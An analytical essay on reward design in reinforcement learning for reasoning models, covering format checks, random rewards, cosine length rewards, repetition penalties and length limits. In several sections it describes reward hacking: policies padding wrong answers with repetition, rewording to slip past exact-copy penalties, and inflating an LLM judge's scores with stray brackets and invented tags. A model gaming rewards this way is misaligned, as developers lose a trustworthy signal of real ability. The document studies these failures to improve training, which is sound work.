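Rewarding models for using tags and boxed answers became common in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces DeepSeek's template, which requires the model to put its reasoning between think tags and its answer between answer tags. The format reward depends on whether the model does this. Other projects ask for the final answer inside LaTeX's \boxed command, which draws a frame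 around a formula. According to Ackermann and colleagues, developers often add a score for format to a score for correctness, partly to encourage reasoning and partly to distinguish the final answer from numbers mentioned in the reasoning.

### What the pattern matches

The check is usually a regular expression, a pattern that a program compares with the text. Hugging Face's TRL library has offered two. An example in its GRPO manual requires a think block followed immediately by an answer block, with nothing before or after them. A ready-made function in the library requires only that the completion start with a think block and contain no second opening think tag. Both return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

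| Completion | Manual's example | Library function |
|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning in think tags, then an answer in answer tags | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a space between the two blocks | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with the reasoning spread over several lines | 0 | 1 |
| Empty think tags, then empty answer tags | 1 | 1 |
| Think tags around "la la la", then nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Two think blocks, then an answer block | 1 | 0 |

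Neither pattern tests the content of the reasoning, so an empty block gets the same reward as a careful derivation. A policy can open the tags, close them immediately, and then answer as it did before.

The manual's example also rejects good completions. In a regular expression, the symbol for "any character" does not match a line break unless the programmer turns on an option, and the example leaves that option off. A derivation set out over several lines therefore gets 0. A completion that copies DeepSeek's template exactly as Xin and colleagues print it also gets 0, because the template has a space between the two blocks. Some chat templates put the opening think tag in the prompt, so the completion starts after the tag and both patterns always return 0.

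### When few answers are right

A format bonus can dominate early training, when the policy rarely earns the correctness reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before training, the model scored 3.0 percent on the test questions. If every question were equally hard for it, a group of eight completions would contain no right answer 78 percent of the time. With only a correctness reward, every completion in such a group would score 0, and the policy would learn nothing from it. But if 30 percent of completions have the required format, 94 percent of groups contain both formatted and unformatted completions. Most early updates would therefore depend only on the format.

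In standard GRPO, a smaller bonus doesn't change this, because the advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. The size of the bonus matters only once a group contains a right answer. Suppose one of eight completions is right and formatted, one is wrong but formatted, and the other six are wrong and unformatted. The right one earns 1 plus the bonus.

| Completion | Advantage with a bonus of 1 | Advantage with a bonus of 0.1 |
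|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted | +2.33 | +2.63 |
| Wrong, formatted | +0.90 | −0.14 |
| Wrong, unformatted (six) | −0.54 | −0.42 |

With the larger bonus, the update still makes the wrong answer more probable. The bonus matters less as the policy learns the format, because when all eight completions are formatted, they all receive it and their rewards differ only in correctness.

Ackermann and colleagues found that the early emphasis on format can do lasting harm. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Without regularization, their small model came close to a perfect format score and reached 52.1 percent accuracy on GSM8K. They added gradient regularization, a penalty on the size of the gradient, which favors solutions whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. This raised accuracy to 56.2 percent, though the model followed the format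 slightly less well. A KL penalty gave only 44.2 percent. They describe the excessive focus on format as a kind of reward hacking, even though the policy could not exploit either reward on its own.

The result held across three random seeds, but the explanation is less certain. In another experiment, with harder problems and a larger model, gradient regularization also raised accuracy, from 54.8 to 57.6 percent. Ackermann and colleagues attributed that improvement to difficult questions that ordinary training had neglected. The same may have happened on GSM8K.

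### Training on form alone

Xin and colleagues trained without the correct answers. Their format reward is 1 if a completion contains a box whose contents SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, can read as valid mathematics. An empty box or one containing "x +* 2" gets 0. A box containing the number 1 gets the full reward for any question.

They also tried adding a length reward. If x is the completion's length as a share of the maximum, and p is a turning point that they set to 0.5, this reward is

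1 − (1 − x/p)² for x up to p, and 1 − 2 · ((x − p)/(1 − p))² above it.

The length reward rises from 0 to a peak of 1 when the completion uses half of the available length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A completion with a valid box gets 1 plus the length reward, and one without a valid box gets at most 0. If the maximum is 3,072 tokens, a ten-token completion with the number 1 in a box gets about 1.01, and 1,536 tokens of nonsense ending in the same box get 2.

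Six models were trained with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
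| Llama 3.1 8B, further pretrained | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

The format reward alone raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 15.0 points, compared with 16.4 points from training on correct answers. The corresponding gains were 11.7 and 20.0 points for the Llama model, and 4.1 and 9.3 for Mathstral, Mistral's mathematics model. Xin and colleagues emphasize that format and length rewards together reached more than 90 percent of the correctness-trained score on every model. That comparison overstates the method's effect because the scores include what each model could do before training. The two rewards together produced 85 percent of the gain from training on correct answers for Llama and 78 percent for the largest Qwen model.

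At 7 billion parameters, the evidence that the format-and-length policy outperformed the correctness policy is also weak. The format-and-length policy solved two more of the 30 AIME problems, and those two problems account for 2.2 of the 3.8 points between the policies' averages.

Most of the improvement came in the first 15 or so training steps. The format-only policy improved as quickly as the correctness policy during those steps, then leveled off. The starting model often wrote one boxed answer after another, which Xin and colleagues detected by measuring the longest repeated stretch of text in each answer. This repetition was present at the start of both the correctness run and the format-and-length run and disappeared from both after about 15 steps, so it apparently came from the starting model rather than being learned to earn the reward.

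The policy seems to have learned to present answers it could already find. When Xin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model got at least one right on 94.0 percent of problems, and the trained versions did so on 94.0 to 94.4 percent. In a separate comparison with one sampled answer per problem, format-only training raised the share of correctly formatted answers by 9.0 points and the share of right answers by 8.4. Fine-tuning the model on its own correctly formatted answers worked equally well. DeepSeek-Math scored 1.0 percent on MATH-500 before training, which also seems due more to poor presentation than to an inability to find answers.

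### Format and random rewards across model families

A format reward at least requires the policy to finish and state an answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a random reward, which gave each completion 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. The format reward gave 1 to any completion with a non-empty box, which Qwen2.5-Math's standard prompt already requests. The paper also tested a reward for answers that matched a label known to be wrong. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy, which started at 49.4 percent.

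| Reward | Change after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Most common of the model's own answers | +27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | +21.4 |
| Format | +13.8 |

At step 150, the format reward had reached 71.4 percent and the random reward 65.0, so the format run must have lost about eight points in the second half of training. Stopping both runs at step 150 would have reversed their final ranking.

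Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly when rewarded for format or for wrong answers, but not consistently with random rewards. Two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and the instruction-tuned one got worse with the format reward. Llama models mostly gained little from uninformative rewards or declined. Xin and colleagues had more success with a Llama model, but theirs had received extra pretraining to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test new rewards on several model families, since much of the earlier work had relied on Qwen.

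### Why an uninformative reward can raise scores

In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues pointed to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

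Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the habit directly. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 64.4 percent without training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. A reward for the word "python", as crude a heuristic as any length rule, also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. When they gave the format reward only to answers without that word, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer gained from it.

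The habit of writing code can't be the whole explanation. If the model's accuracy had stayed the same both on answers with code and on answers without it, using code in 95.6 percent of answers would have raised the score to only about 59 percent, but the random-reward run ended near 71 percent. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found gains from uninformative rewards in a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where the model almost never wrote code.

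Code reasoning does not explain how random rewards could reinforce any habit, since rewards that don't depend on the text push a habit's probability up and down equally on average. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which GRPO applies to its updates as PPO does. If the limits are 1.2 and 0.8 times a token's earlier probability, a token that starts at 0.9 has limits of 1.08 and 0.72. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping restricts only the downward pushes. A token that starts at 0.01 can reach both limits. Over many random updates, clipping can therefore make likely tokens more likely. For Qwen2.5-Math, these would include the tokens that begin a piece of Python.

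Without clipping, the main comparison runs did not improve in this way over 650 steps, although performance in runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance. Clipping is not needed when the reward carries some information. When Xin and colleagues switched it off for their format-and-length reward, the average score fell only from 56.8 to 55.0 percent. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy.

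*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, test contamination. If Qwen's pretraining data contained MATH-500 problems with their solutions, training might only have made the model recite them more reliably. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, random and incorrect rewards produced little or unstable improvement. Shao and colleagues' results also support this explanation. On AIME 2024, the format reward added 10.3 points and the reward for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the reward for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

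Xin and colleagues' format reward did better on recent problems. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 3.3 to 16.7 percent, the same as rewarding correct answers did. With one attempt per problem, the model went from solving one problem to solving five, which is weak evidence on its own. But across three benchmarks that they considered uncontaminated, the average rose from 5.2 to 14.6 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when correct answers were rewarded. Better-presented answers could explain this gain, but memorized solutions would not.

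*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searched the model for layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. The study treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. But a question would also meet this test if the model had only learned to put its answer in the right place, so the study assumes part of what it set out to explain.

A more ordinary explanation is that the models were bad at ending their answers before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found repetition in about 20 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 and about 40 percent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, compared with 2 percent for a small Llama model. Showing the 7-billion-parameter model one worked example in the prompt raised its score from 51.0 to 75.4 percent. The study concludes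 that training on one problem corrects format but also brings improvements that a format reward or a worked example can't easily provide.

These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably differs between benchmarks. Results with random rewards also vary so much that a single run is weak evidence about a model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards under several conditions, each with 16 or 32 random seeds, and measured its accuracy on grade-school mathematics. In one run, trained on unrelated multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 18.5 to 86.5 percent between steps 400 and 500. In another, accuracy was 86.0 percent at step 300 but 22.5 percent at the end. The flat OLMo2 results in Shao and colleagues' experiments may therefore not hold for every seed or set of prompts.

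### Testing with a benchmark score

A rise in a benchmark score during training does not show that the reward contains information about which answers are right. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers.

A serious bug could stay hidden in the same way. Suppose a faulty answer checker accepted any valid expression in a box. The correctness reward would then be identical to Xin and colleagues' format reward, and the 7-billion-parameter model would have finished at 51.6 percent instead of 53.0. Few people would investigate a shortfall of 1.4 points. With the Llama model, the same bug would have lowered the score by 8.3 points, which is easier to notice. A developer can test for the bug more quickly, without any training, by giving the checker a right answer and a wrong one, each inside and outside the box, and looking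 at the four scores.

A format-only run from the same starting model, repeated with several seeds, makes a better baseline than the untrained model. A well-prompted untrained model is also a useful comparison. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned several claims about reinforcement learning, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, because the papers reported lower scores for their starting models than official evaluations did. The sampling method also affects the starting score. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen model scored 50.8 percent on MATH-500 when it always chose the most probable token and 61.7 percent when it sampled with some randomness.

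Part of a reported gain can come from the scoring program. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested four released pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions in subjects other than mathematics. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Lyu scored the same texts with several public answer extractors and with one that reads a stated answer whether or not it is in a box. In comparisons where a public extractor reported a clear gain and Lyu's could read enough of both models' answers, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82 percent of the reported gain came from where the models wrote their answers. Language models that read a sample of these responses put the share at 77 percent. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the extractor-based figure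 from 82 to 75 percent.

In one of Lyu's examples, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that looked only for boxes counted only the trained model's answer. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose to use some of these extractors on multiple-choice questions, so these figures do not apply directly to published scores. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from format. On mathematics benchmarks, both models boxed nearly all the answers they stated, so a change in where answers appear cannot explain the MATH-500 results. Unfinished answers can still explain them, since a text that never reaches an answer gets 0 from any extractor.

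### Right answers in the wrong format

A strict scorer can also make a capable model look incompetent. The OLMo-2 run reached its 86.5 percent under lenient scoring, which accepts the right number anywhere in the output. Its strict score was zero because it never wrote the four hash signs that GSM8K puts before the final answer.

The same convention also affected scores in *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The instructions asked for hash signs on GSM8K problems and a box on problems from MATH, a harder set. In three of the runs, a single learned reward model scored everything. All three policies scored 0.00 percent on GSM8K after training, down from 32.0 before, because they had started putting every answer in a box. On MATH, where the instructions did ask for a box, the same policies rose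 from 19.8 percent to 35.8, 67.0 and 72.6.

Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. The term fits loosely, because no rule rewarded the policies for boxes. The reward models evidently gave too little weight to which format the prompt had requested, so the policies lost no reward by using one format for everything. A policy can also exploit markup more actively. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the correctness rule on GSM8K with a language model that compared each answer with the solution, and the policy learned to raise its scores with surplus brackets and invented tags. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent while the judge's scores rose.

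When Feng and colleagues rewarded the mathematics answers by numeric match instead, Qwen3-8B reached 95.3 percent on GSM8K. Much of that rise probably also came from format, since the untrained model's 32.0 percent is low for grade-school problems. On MATH, this policy scored 53.8 percent, well below two of the policies that had scored zero on GSM8K. One of those two solved 72.6 percent of the competition problems in MATH, so it can still do grade-school arithmetic, and its zero on GSM8K reflects only where it wrote its answers.

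## A length reward gamed by repetition, and the penalty added to stop it

The length reward that Xin and colleagues tested ignored whether the answer was right. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a reward in which length had opposite effects for right and wrong answers. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions with right answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They then trained it with PPO on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with a limit of 14,336 tokens per completion.

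Training was unstable with a plain correctness reward, worth 1 for a right answer. The policy wrote longer and longer solutions until many of them hit the token limit, and its accuracy eventually dropped to near zero. The same happened with a Qwen model. The share of completions that overran the limit leveled off below 100 percent. Yeo and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the limit itself discourages length, since an unfinished completion gets no reward.

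### The cosine reward

Their replacement uses half a cosine wave to move smoothly between two values. For a completion of L tokens and a limit of L_max,

reward = r_L + ½ · (r_0 − r_L) · (1 + cos(π · L / L_max)),

where r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L the reward just below the limit. In the main runs, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as the completion got longer, and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A completion that reached the limit got −10.

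With these values, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Shorter right answers score higher than longer ones because they use less compute. Longer wrong answers are penalized less than shorter ones, because Yeo and colleagues wanted the policy to think longer about problems it was likely to get wrong.

The formula in the paper's appendix does the opposite if copied literally. It is a function from learning-rate schedules that takes a minimum and a maximum as arguments, and in the main text, r_0 is the minimum and r_L is the maximum. The cosine equals 1 at length zero, so the function returns r_L there. The table shows both versions for completions at a quarter and three quarters of the limit.

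| Completion | As the paper describes it | As printed |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| Right, 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | 1.85 |
| Wrong, 3,584 tokens | −8.54 | −1.46 |
| Wrong, 10,752 tokens | −1.46 | −8.54 |

With the cosine reward, the Llama model's length and training accuracy were much steadier than with the plain correctness reward, and its benchmark results improved. With more training, though, the model began lengthening its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which suggests that it used fewer alternative approaches.

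### Why low accuracy encourages padding

The reward's own numbers explain much of this. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and extra text does not change p. Each additional token then changes the expected reward in proportion to

10 · (1 − p) − 1 · p = 10 − 11p,

because the reward spans ten points for wrong answers and only one point for right ones. The result is positive whenever p is below about 91 percent. At 50 percent it is 4.5, and at 10 percent it is 8.9, so the pressure to write more is about twice as strong on a question that the policy usually gets wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model solved 50.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500, so most of its training questions probably favored longer text.

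Padding is also easier to learn than mathematics. Near the middle of the length range, another 1,000 tokens raise the reward for a wrong answer by about 1.1. The policy would have to raise its chance of being right by about 17 percentage points to gain as much without changing the length. Yeo and colleagues hoped the extra tokens would contain useful reasoning, but a wrong answer of a given length gets the same reward whether they do or not. The incentive to pad weakens only near the length limit, where the cosine flattens and a completion that exceeds it loses ten points.

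Yeo and colleagues observed the same relationship during training. When accuracy was low, the cosine reward pushed length up harder, the policy repeated itself more, and they needed a stronger penalty to limit the repetition. They suggest adjusting the penalty during training but did not test this.

They also varied the reward values. When right answers earned more for being longer, length grew explosively. When right answers earned 10 to 9 points instead of 6 to 5, with the same scale for wrong answers, the policy wrote less. Yeo and colleagues call this trained risk aversion: if a right answer earns little compared with what a wrong one loses, the policy has to be more confident before it commits to an answer. But the policy can't avoid the risk by continuing forever, since it loses ten points for reaching the limit, and a larger reward for right answers should also make further thought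 more worthwhile. The way many PPO programs divide advantages by their spread may also explain the result, because a wider gap between right and wrong answers increases the spread and so shrinks the differences due to length.

### The penalty, token by token

Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty applies to exact repeats of sequences of N tokens. The program starts with an empty set and moves a window of N tokens along the completion, one token at a time. At each position, if the sequence in the window is already in the set, the program gives every token in the window a reward of P. It then adds the sequence to the set.

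With N = 3 and each word treated as a token, the first four windows of "so x is two so x is two" contain new sequences. The fifth contains "so x is" again, so the program penalizes the fifth, sixth and seventh words. The sixth contains "x is two" again, so it penalizes the sixth, seventh and eighth. It doesn't penalize the first four words. The program sets the penalty to P instead of adding P each time, so the sixth and seventh words, which are in both windows, lose P only once.

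In the experiments, N was 40 and P was −0.05. A 40-token window can still detect a short loop. If a policy repeats a six-token phrase for 600 tokens, the window starting at the seventh token matches the one starting at the first, and every token from the seventh on receives a penalty of 0.05. These penalties total 29.7 points, whereas 600 extra tokens would raise the reward of a wrong answer by less than 0.7.

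Yeo and colleagues compared two training runs, one with the penalty and one without, and report better benchmark scores and shorter reasoning with it. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty helped. They plot the scores instead of tabulating them and trained each version once, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

### Where the penalty falls

Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole completion. A deduction at the end counts against every token, including the useful steps before the loop. PPO's value model can correct for some of this by predicting the deduction, but the policy still needs many examples to learn which tokens caused it. With penalties on individual tokens, text written after a loop is no longer penalized for it.

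Text before the loop still does, because PPO credits each token with the rewards that follow it. To limit this, Yeo and colleagues gave the two rewards separate discount factors, which determine how quickly a reward loses weight with distance. The advantage of the token at position t becomes

A_t = Σ_k (γ_c^k · c_(t+k) + γ_p^k · p_(t+k)) − V_t,

where c is the cosine reward, which arrives only at the end, p is the repetition penalty at each token, and V_t is the value model's prediction. A factor of 1 means no discounting. With γ_p = 0.99, a penalty 500 tokens later keeps less than 1 percent of its weight. For the 600-token loop above, the first penalized token carries a total of about −5, and a token 500 places earlier carries about −0.03. With γ_p = 1, both would carry the full −29.7.

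The reward for correctness must be discounted more slowly, because an idea early in a solution may matter thousands of tokens later. With γ_c = 0.99, a step 1,000 tokens before the end receives less than one ten-thousandth of the final reward. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024, TheoremQA (questions that require theorems from mathematics and science) and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Every run below the first row used the repetition penalty.

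| γ_c | γ_p | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

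Discounting the correctness reward clearly hurt, since with γ_c = 0.99 the policy did worse on all four benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. The evidence for discounting the penalty is weaker. A factor of 0.999 did better than no discounting on three benchmarks, but 0.99, the value used in most of the paper's other runs, did better on only one. These differences are small enough that another training run might change the ranking.

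The policy with γ_c = 0.99 also abandoned approaches more quickly and wrote "alternatively," more often. The word had become rarer when the policy padded its answers with repetition. A developer therefore can't judge from its frequency alone whether reasoning has improved.

### Three-word sequences in ordinary algebra

The simpler penalty, based on the share of three-word sequences that repeat earlier ones, needs no token positions. If a policy writes "let me check that again" four times in a row, only five of the 18 three-word sequences are distinct, so the text scores 1 − 5/18, or 0.72. Now take a correct derivation that factors a quadratic:

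x² + 5x + 6 = 0
x² + 2x + 3x + 6 = 0
x ( x + 2 ) + 3 ( x + 2 ) = 0
( x + 2 ) ( x + 3 ) = 0

If each item between spaces counts as a word, this text has 41 three-word sequences, 31 of them distinct, and scores 0.24. It repeats no line, but algebra repeats short sequences because each line carries over most of the previous one. A longer derivation with the same few symbols would usually score higher, and a policy could lower its score by skipping steps. By contrast, Yeo and colleagues' rule with N = 40 would not penalize the derivation.

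### The cost in HAPO

In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) used GRPO to make a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model more concise, and tried a short window in training. Their reward gave 1 for a right answer and added a length term, which favored right answers shorter than the policy's previous shortest right answer to the same problem. In one experiment, they also subtracted the share of tokens in repeated three-token sequences. The table shows accuracy, with average length in tokens in brackets.

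| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.65% (2,066) | 79.15% (6,449) | 29.38% (14,615) |
| Correctness and length | 79.08% (661) | 81.05% (2,978) | 26.56% (8,171) |
| The same, with repetition penalty | 73.57% (404) | 73.05% (2,782) | 17.71% (6,996) |

The penalty lowered accuracy by a further 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 percentage points. Huang, Zhang and Cardie suspect it was too strong and suggest longer sequences or a smaller weight.

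The factoring example supports their suspicion. Of its 43 symbols, 20 are part of a three-symbol sequence that has already appeared. The penalty would therefore be 0.47, almost half the reward for a right answer before the length term. If the program also counts the first copy of each repeated sequence, the penalty would be 0.72.

A repetition penalty of 0.47 can make a right answer score lower than a wrong one. Without the penalty, the length term could take at most 0.7 from a right answer, leaving at least 0.3, and a wrong answer could earn at most 0. With the penalty, a long right answer can fall to −0.17, below a short wrong answer that repeats nothing.

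The small groups may have added to the damage, since Huang, Zhang and Cardie sampled only two completions per problem. In a group of two, standard GRPO gives the completion with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between their rewards. If two right answers have the same length, a single extra repeated sequence in one of them is enough to give it an advantage of −1. A smaller weight on the penalty would not change that, but it would help where the penalty had ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

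HAPO's reward also gave the policy little incentive to pad its answers, because the length term already favored shorter ones. Adding the penalty shortened answers further, most visibly on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where they shrank by another 39 percent. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, the penalty instead counteracted an incentive to write more.

### Repetition in different words

Both penalties count exact copies, so a policy can avoid them by rewording. With N = 40, changing one token in every 40 is enough if each change produces a new sequence. For example, the policy could write "Check 1: the result is still consistent", then the same sentence with "Check 2", and so on. Every 40-token window would contain a new number, so the program would find no repeats. Counting three-word sequences would catch most of this, but it would also penalize the algebra above.

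Yeo and colleagues print a sample from the run with both discount factors at 0.99 that shows a milder form of the problem. While working on the equation p(p(x)) = x, the policy considers whether the solutions might not be fixed points, then whether p might be a bijection, then notes that the problem statement specifies four solutions, and then proposes to find the roots of p(p(x)) − x. The passage returns to the same equation in almost every sentence and makes little progress, but its wording keeps changing. Yeo and colleagues chose the sample to illustrate impatience, and it doesn't show that the policy had learned to evade the penalty.

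A gzip check like the one Fan and colleagues used also relies on exact copies, so it would miss reworded repetition. A program has to compare meanings to catch that, for instance by using a language model as a judge.

### A total that cannot fall below zero

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used such a judge for a single problem from AIME 2025. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. A completion with 117 in its final box earned 1, and one with 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. For any other completion, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25.

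Clay and colleagues subtracted 0.3 if the judge found circular reasoning and the final answer was not exactly right. They subtracted 0.5 if the completion did not end with a boxed answer, then raised any negative total to zero. The table shows the effect on a completion that reaches the steps in order but not the right answer.

| Steps reached | No penalty | Loop | Missing box | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
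| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First three | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First four | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

So the penalties still matter for wrong answers, but only for those with partial credit to lose. A completion that has reached no step gets 0 whether it stops after a line or loops until the token limit. If every attempt at a problem is like this, the policy learns nothing about loops from that problem, and this may happen often on hard problems. The penalty for a missing box has a similar effect because it cancels the credit for the first four steps, so the loop penalty can't lower the reward of a completion that got no further.

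The floor would make both penalties useless for wrong answers under an ordinary correctness reward, because those answers already start at 0. Under Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward, it would give every wrong answer 0 regardless of length. The repetition penalty would then have no effect on wrong answers, but the model would also have no incentive to pad them.

Clay and colleagues write that they introduced the loop penalty because policies often repeat early steps to collect partial credit. But their formula counts each step only once, so repeating a step already earns no extra credit. The training run does show that partial credit can help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9 percent of attempts before training, 10.2 percent after training on correctness alone, and 92.2 percent after training with the detailed reward. However, the run covered only one problem, and the two rewards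 differed in both partial credit and penalties.

In another run, Clay and colleagues first trained a copy of the model to avoid the right answer, 117, and then trained it with the detailed reward. It never gave 117, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn. By then, few completions can have lost reward to either penalty. The result does not show whether the judge had discouraged loops or the policy had never produced many.

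### Repetition and brevity under confidence-based rewards

A policy can also collapse into repetition when the reward has no length term. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems without using the solutions. They based the rewards on the policy's own confidence or on agreement among its answers.

| Reward | Main failure |
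|---|---|
| Product of the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability per token | Repetition |
| Low average entropy per token | Repetition |
| Self-certainty, the average distance from a uniform distribution | Slow decline |
| Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |

The first collapse happens because a completion's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer completions tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token completion has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token completion about 0.00003. The policy can therefore raise its reward by stopping early, whether or not it has solved the problem.

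Averaging has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, and the policy then repeats one sentence for 900 tokens. Each repeated token is almost certain, so the entropy of the repeated text averages 0.01, and the average over the whole completion falls to about 0.06. The reasoning is unchanged, but the reward rises because most of the completion is now predictable text.

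He et al. suggest that dividing the first reward by length, for instance by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce its bias toward short answers. But the average log-probability is the second reward in the table, which led to repetition, so the change might replace one collapse with the other.

Averaging can't fully explain the repetition, because self-certainty is also an average over tokens and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He et al. attribute its slower decline to its pushing the policy less aggressively toward confident predictions. Voting compares only the final answers, so making the tokens before them more predictable does not increase the reward.

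The two kinds of reward therefore favor repetition for different reasons. For a wrong answer, the cosine reward increases with any additional text, and copying is an easy way to produce it. The entropy rewards are higher for predictable text, and copies are highly predictable. A penalty on repeated sequences would remove copies in both cases, but a policy trained on entropy could turn to other predictable text, such as counting upward from 1. Each next number is nearly certain, and no three-number sequence repeats.

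## Penalties for long reasoning

Repetition penalties discourage repeated text, but a reasoning model can also write far more than a problem needs without repeating itself. Each token takes time and money to generate, so developers often add a reward that falls as completions get longer. Such a penalty applies equally to useful and useless steps, and the policy can always reduce it by reasoning less.

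### DAPO's soft limit

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalizes length only near the token limit. For a completion of L tokens, a limit of L_max and a margin of M tokens below it, the penalty is

- 0 if L is at most L_max − M,
- (L_max − M − L) / M inside the margin,
- −1 if L exceeds L_max.

TRL now includes this rule as a function. The example in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* has a limit of 100 tokens and a margin of 20, so the penalty starts after 80 tokens and an answer of 90 tokens loses 0.5. The page wrongly describes the margin setting as the minimum completion length. An answer of one token loses nothing, and a developer who raised the setting to get longer answers would make the penalty start earlier.

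Training programs usually give truncated completions a bad reward, which can penalize a sound derivation merely for running long. To fix this, DAPO first left these completions out of the loss, then added the gradual penalty. In its runs, the penalty started at 16,384 tokens and reached −1 at 20,480. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer just inside the limit still scored about 0, more than any wrong answer.

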